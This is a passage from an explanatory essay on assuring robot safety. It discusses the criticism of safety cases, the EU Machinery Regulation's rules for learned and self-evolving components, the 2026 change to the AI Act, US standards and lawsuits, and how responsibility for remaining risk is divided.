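Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

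Defenders reply that the remedy is for reviewers to attack the argument. They can write down "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or a piece of evidence might be wrong, and require an answer to each. One defeater might be that all 3,000 test handovers at the bench involved the same two workers. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep such documents but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". These remedies depend on reviewers having the time and independence to find fault, which is harder to secure when the maker pays for the review and has already announced a sales date.

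The other common objection is that an assessor's confidence numbers may be little more than a feeling. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims at the bench, the probability that all four are true is about 81% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 80% if they are not. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the 95% estimates. In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they could produce implausible results.

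The usual reply is that assessors have to judge their confidence anyway, and numbers make it easier to see where they disagree. Herd and Heinemann also suggest using the numbers to trigger actions, such as more human supervision or retraining. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats a confidence of 0.96 as a measured failure rate.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires many of the same materials as a safety case, though it doesn't use that term. The maker has to identify the hazards, reduce the risks, keep technical documentation for ten years and declare that the machine meets a list of essential health and safety requirements. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially cited for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements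 that standard covers.

These requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet all their objectives, the maker must come as close as possible. The regulation may not apply to every household robot, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment.

Several rules concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

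- The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards from intended changes in behaviour that are foreseeable at the time of sale.
- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- The machine has to record data about safety-related decisions made by software, and someone has to keep them for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

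The second rule suits the arm at the bench, which has one task and a limited reach. For a robot that accepts any household instruction, the "defined task" might be so broad that it excludes very little.

### Which learned components need an outside check?

The regulation requires a third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. When a maker builds such a system into a machine, only the system needs the assessment, not the whole machine. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised for this work, does the assessment.

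The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers networks that stop learning before they are sold, as most do. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours an interpretation based on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learns, which could include some of these frozen networks. The practical effect depends on how the network reaches the market.

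| Learned component | If "self-evolving" includes frozen networks | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A camera network that detects people, sold separately as a protective device | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements and the maker follows them |
| The same network, built into a robot by the robot's maker | Notified body, for that system only | The maker's own assessment |
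| An AI planner with no safety function | The maker's own assessment | The maker's own assessment |

The interpretation matters most in the second row, where a network that protects people might go on sale without an outside check. It matters less in the first row, because existing standards may not cover AI well enough. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, reports a review of about 670 machinery standards. The Commission plans to restrict some of them where they don't cover new requirements, such as those for AI.

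Official guidance on the EU Machinery Regulation might settle the question, but its editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the software company IBF Solutions last updated on 11 November 2026. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

### When does an update create a new machine?

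Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its maker and has to assess the machine again. A physical or digital change counts as substantial if the original maker didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protection. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

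Suppose the plant manager replaces the gripper with a knife and adds a guard that, when opened, stops the arm. If this requires changing the safety control system, the plant becomes the maker. If the manager installs another company's AI planner and the existing light curtain and speed limit still provide enough protection, the change is probably not substantial.

Monthly updates that the original maker planned don't count either. The European Union says in the regulation's introductory notes that the maker's original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. But a maker can hardly assess a model that nobody has trained yet, except by limiting what any future model can do. This is another reason to keep the safety functions separate.

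The definition works less well for hazards that depend on meaning. If new software made a household robot mix bleach with ammonia, the hazard would be new and serious, but the change might not meet the last condition because a guard wouldn't help and the robot's stability wouldn't be the problem. Either way, a private owner who modifies a robot for personal use doesn't become its maker.

### The 2026 change to the AI Act

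The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. It was due to apply directly to some AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, instead moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament passed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

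Industry mainly argued that the rules overlapped. Under the Machinery Regulation, makers already need a notified body to assess certain learning systems, and CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, expected the AI Act to add requirements for the same systems. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) makes a similar argument about cybersecurity, warning of "double compliance cycles" and of standards that arrive too late for makers to use.

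The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the ETUC, Ståhl and Romani (2026) correctly argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, such as letting makers combine the assessment of AI risks with their existing risk management. They also fear that the Commission will write weaker requirements or finish late. Until the Commission acts, makers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

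They also write that the Machinery Regulation currently has "no equivalent AI-specific obligations". The table compares the two laws.

| Subject | What the Machinery Regulation already requires | What the AI Act's rules would add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A description of the data and tests for some autonomous machines | Data that are representative and checked for bias |
| Accuracy | Errors in the control logic must not create hazards | A stated level of accuracy |
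| Cybersecurity | Protection against corruption and foreseeable attacks | Explicit protection against manipulated training data |
| Records | One year of data on safety-related decisions by self-evolving systems | Broader records of how the system operates |
| Human control | People can correct self-evolving systems at all times | Measures against relying too much on the AI |
| Problems after sale | Makers correct unsafe products and inform authorities of risks | Systematic monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

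The Machinery Regulation does have obligations for AI, so the claim is too strong if it means there are none. The ETUC itself had opposed an industry request to postpone the regulation's "AI provisions". But the claim is largely right about training data, which matter most for a network specified only by its data. Several of the rules also apply only to "self-evolving" systems, so they may not cover a frozen network.

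Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a person and leaves no record that the driver or a safety representative could use to find out why. The Machinery Regulation would require a record if the system counted as self-evolving, but only so that the maker could demonstrate compliance to a national authority. The driver would therefore have no right under this rule to see it.

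The AI Act's high-risk requirements had never applied to machinery. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, and the same amendment postponed them to August 2028 for products that stay directly under the AI Act, such as lifts and toys. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its requirements no later than those products. The change therefore takes away no protection that workers already had, though it puts the content of the future rules at risk.

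### Standards and lawsuits in the United States

The United States does not generally require robots to be approved before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Companies mostly follow voluntary consensus standards, which industry, users and other experts write together. The main one for industrial robots, R15.06, adopts ISO 10218. UL 4600 is also voluntary.

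Courts provide much of the pressure to follow these standards. An injured worker usually receives compensation through the employer's insurance and can't sue the employer, but can sue the robot's maker. In many states, the worker has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A maker that ignored a well-known standard is in a weak position, but following one doesn't guarantee a win.

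This system can adapt to new technology without waiting for a legislature, and a large damages award can deter a whole industry. But courts generally act only after someone is hurt, and an injured person may struggle to show which of a network's millions of weights caused the accident. The European system requires more evidence before sale, although manufacturers still produce most of it themselves.

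### Who answers for the risk that remains?

In Europe, the maker takes responsibility for a machine's compliance by signing the declaration of conformity. The maker must also reduce risks in the usual order, with warnings last, so a warning in the manual can't replace a guard the maker could have fitted.

At the bench, this responsibility may fall on two companies. An arm without a tool or a task is usually "partly completed machinery", and its maker is responsible for the arm's design, including its speed monitor. The integrator, which combines the arm, gripper, light curtain and software into a working cell, is the maker of the finished machine. It has to assess how the parts work together, so it would be responsible for a curtain placed too close to the arm. If the plant builds the cell for its own use, it takes on the duties of the finished machine's maker.

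Workplace safety law separately requires employers to assess the risks in their own workplace, train people and maintain the equipment, so an employer would be responsible for worn brakes that nobody inspected. Workers have to follow their training, but Ståhl and Romani argue that accountability for new risks from technology should stay with those who design, make and deploy it. Otherwise a company could blame a forklift driver for failing to correct an AI that was supposed to help.

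A household has no integrator or employer, so more of the responsibility falls on the robot's maker. The owner can accept some risk to themselves, but not on behalf of other people, such as a neighbour's toddler.

Compliance also doesn't settle who pays for an injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was negligent. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it under certain conditions. A maker may avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, in which case the injured person may have to bear the loss. Countries can restrict this defence, and a maker that never thought of caught cords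 could hardly use it, because a simple test would have revealed the danger.
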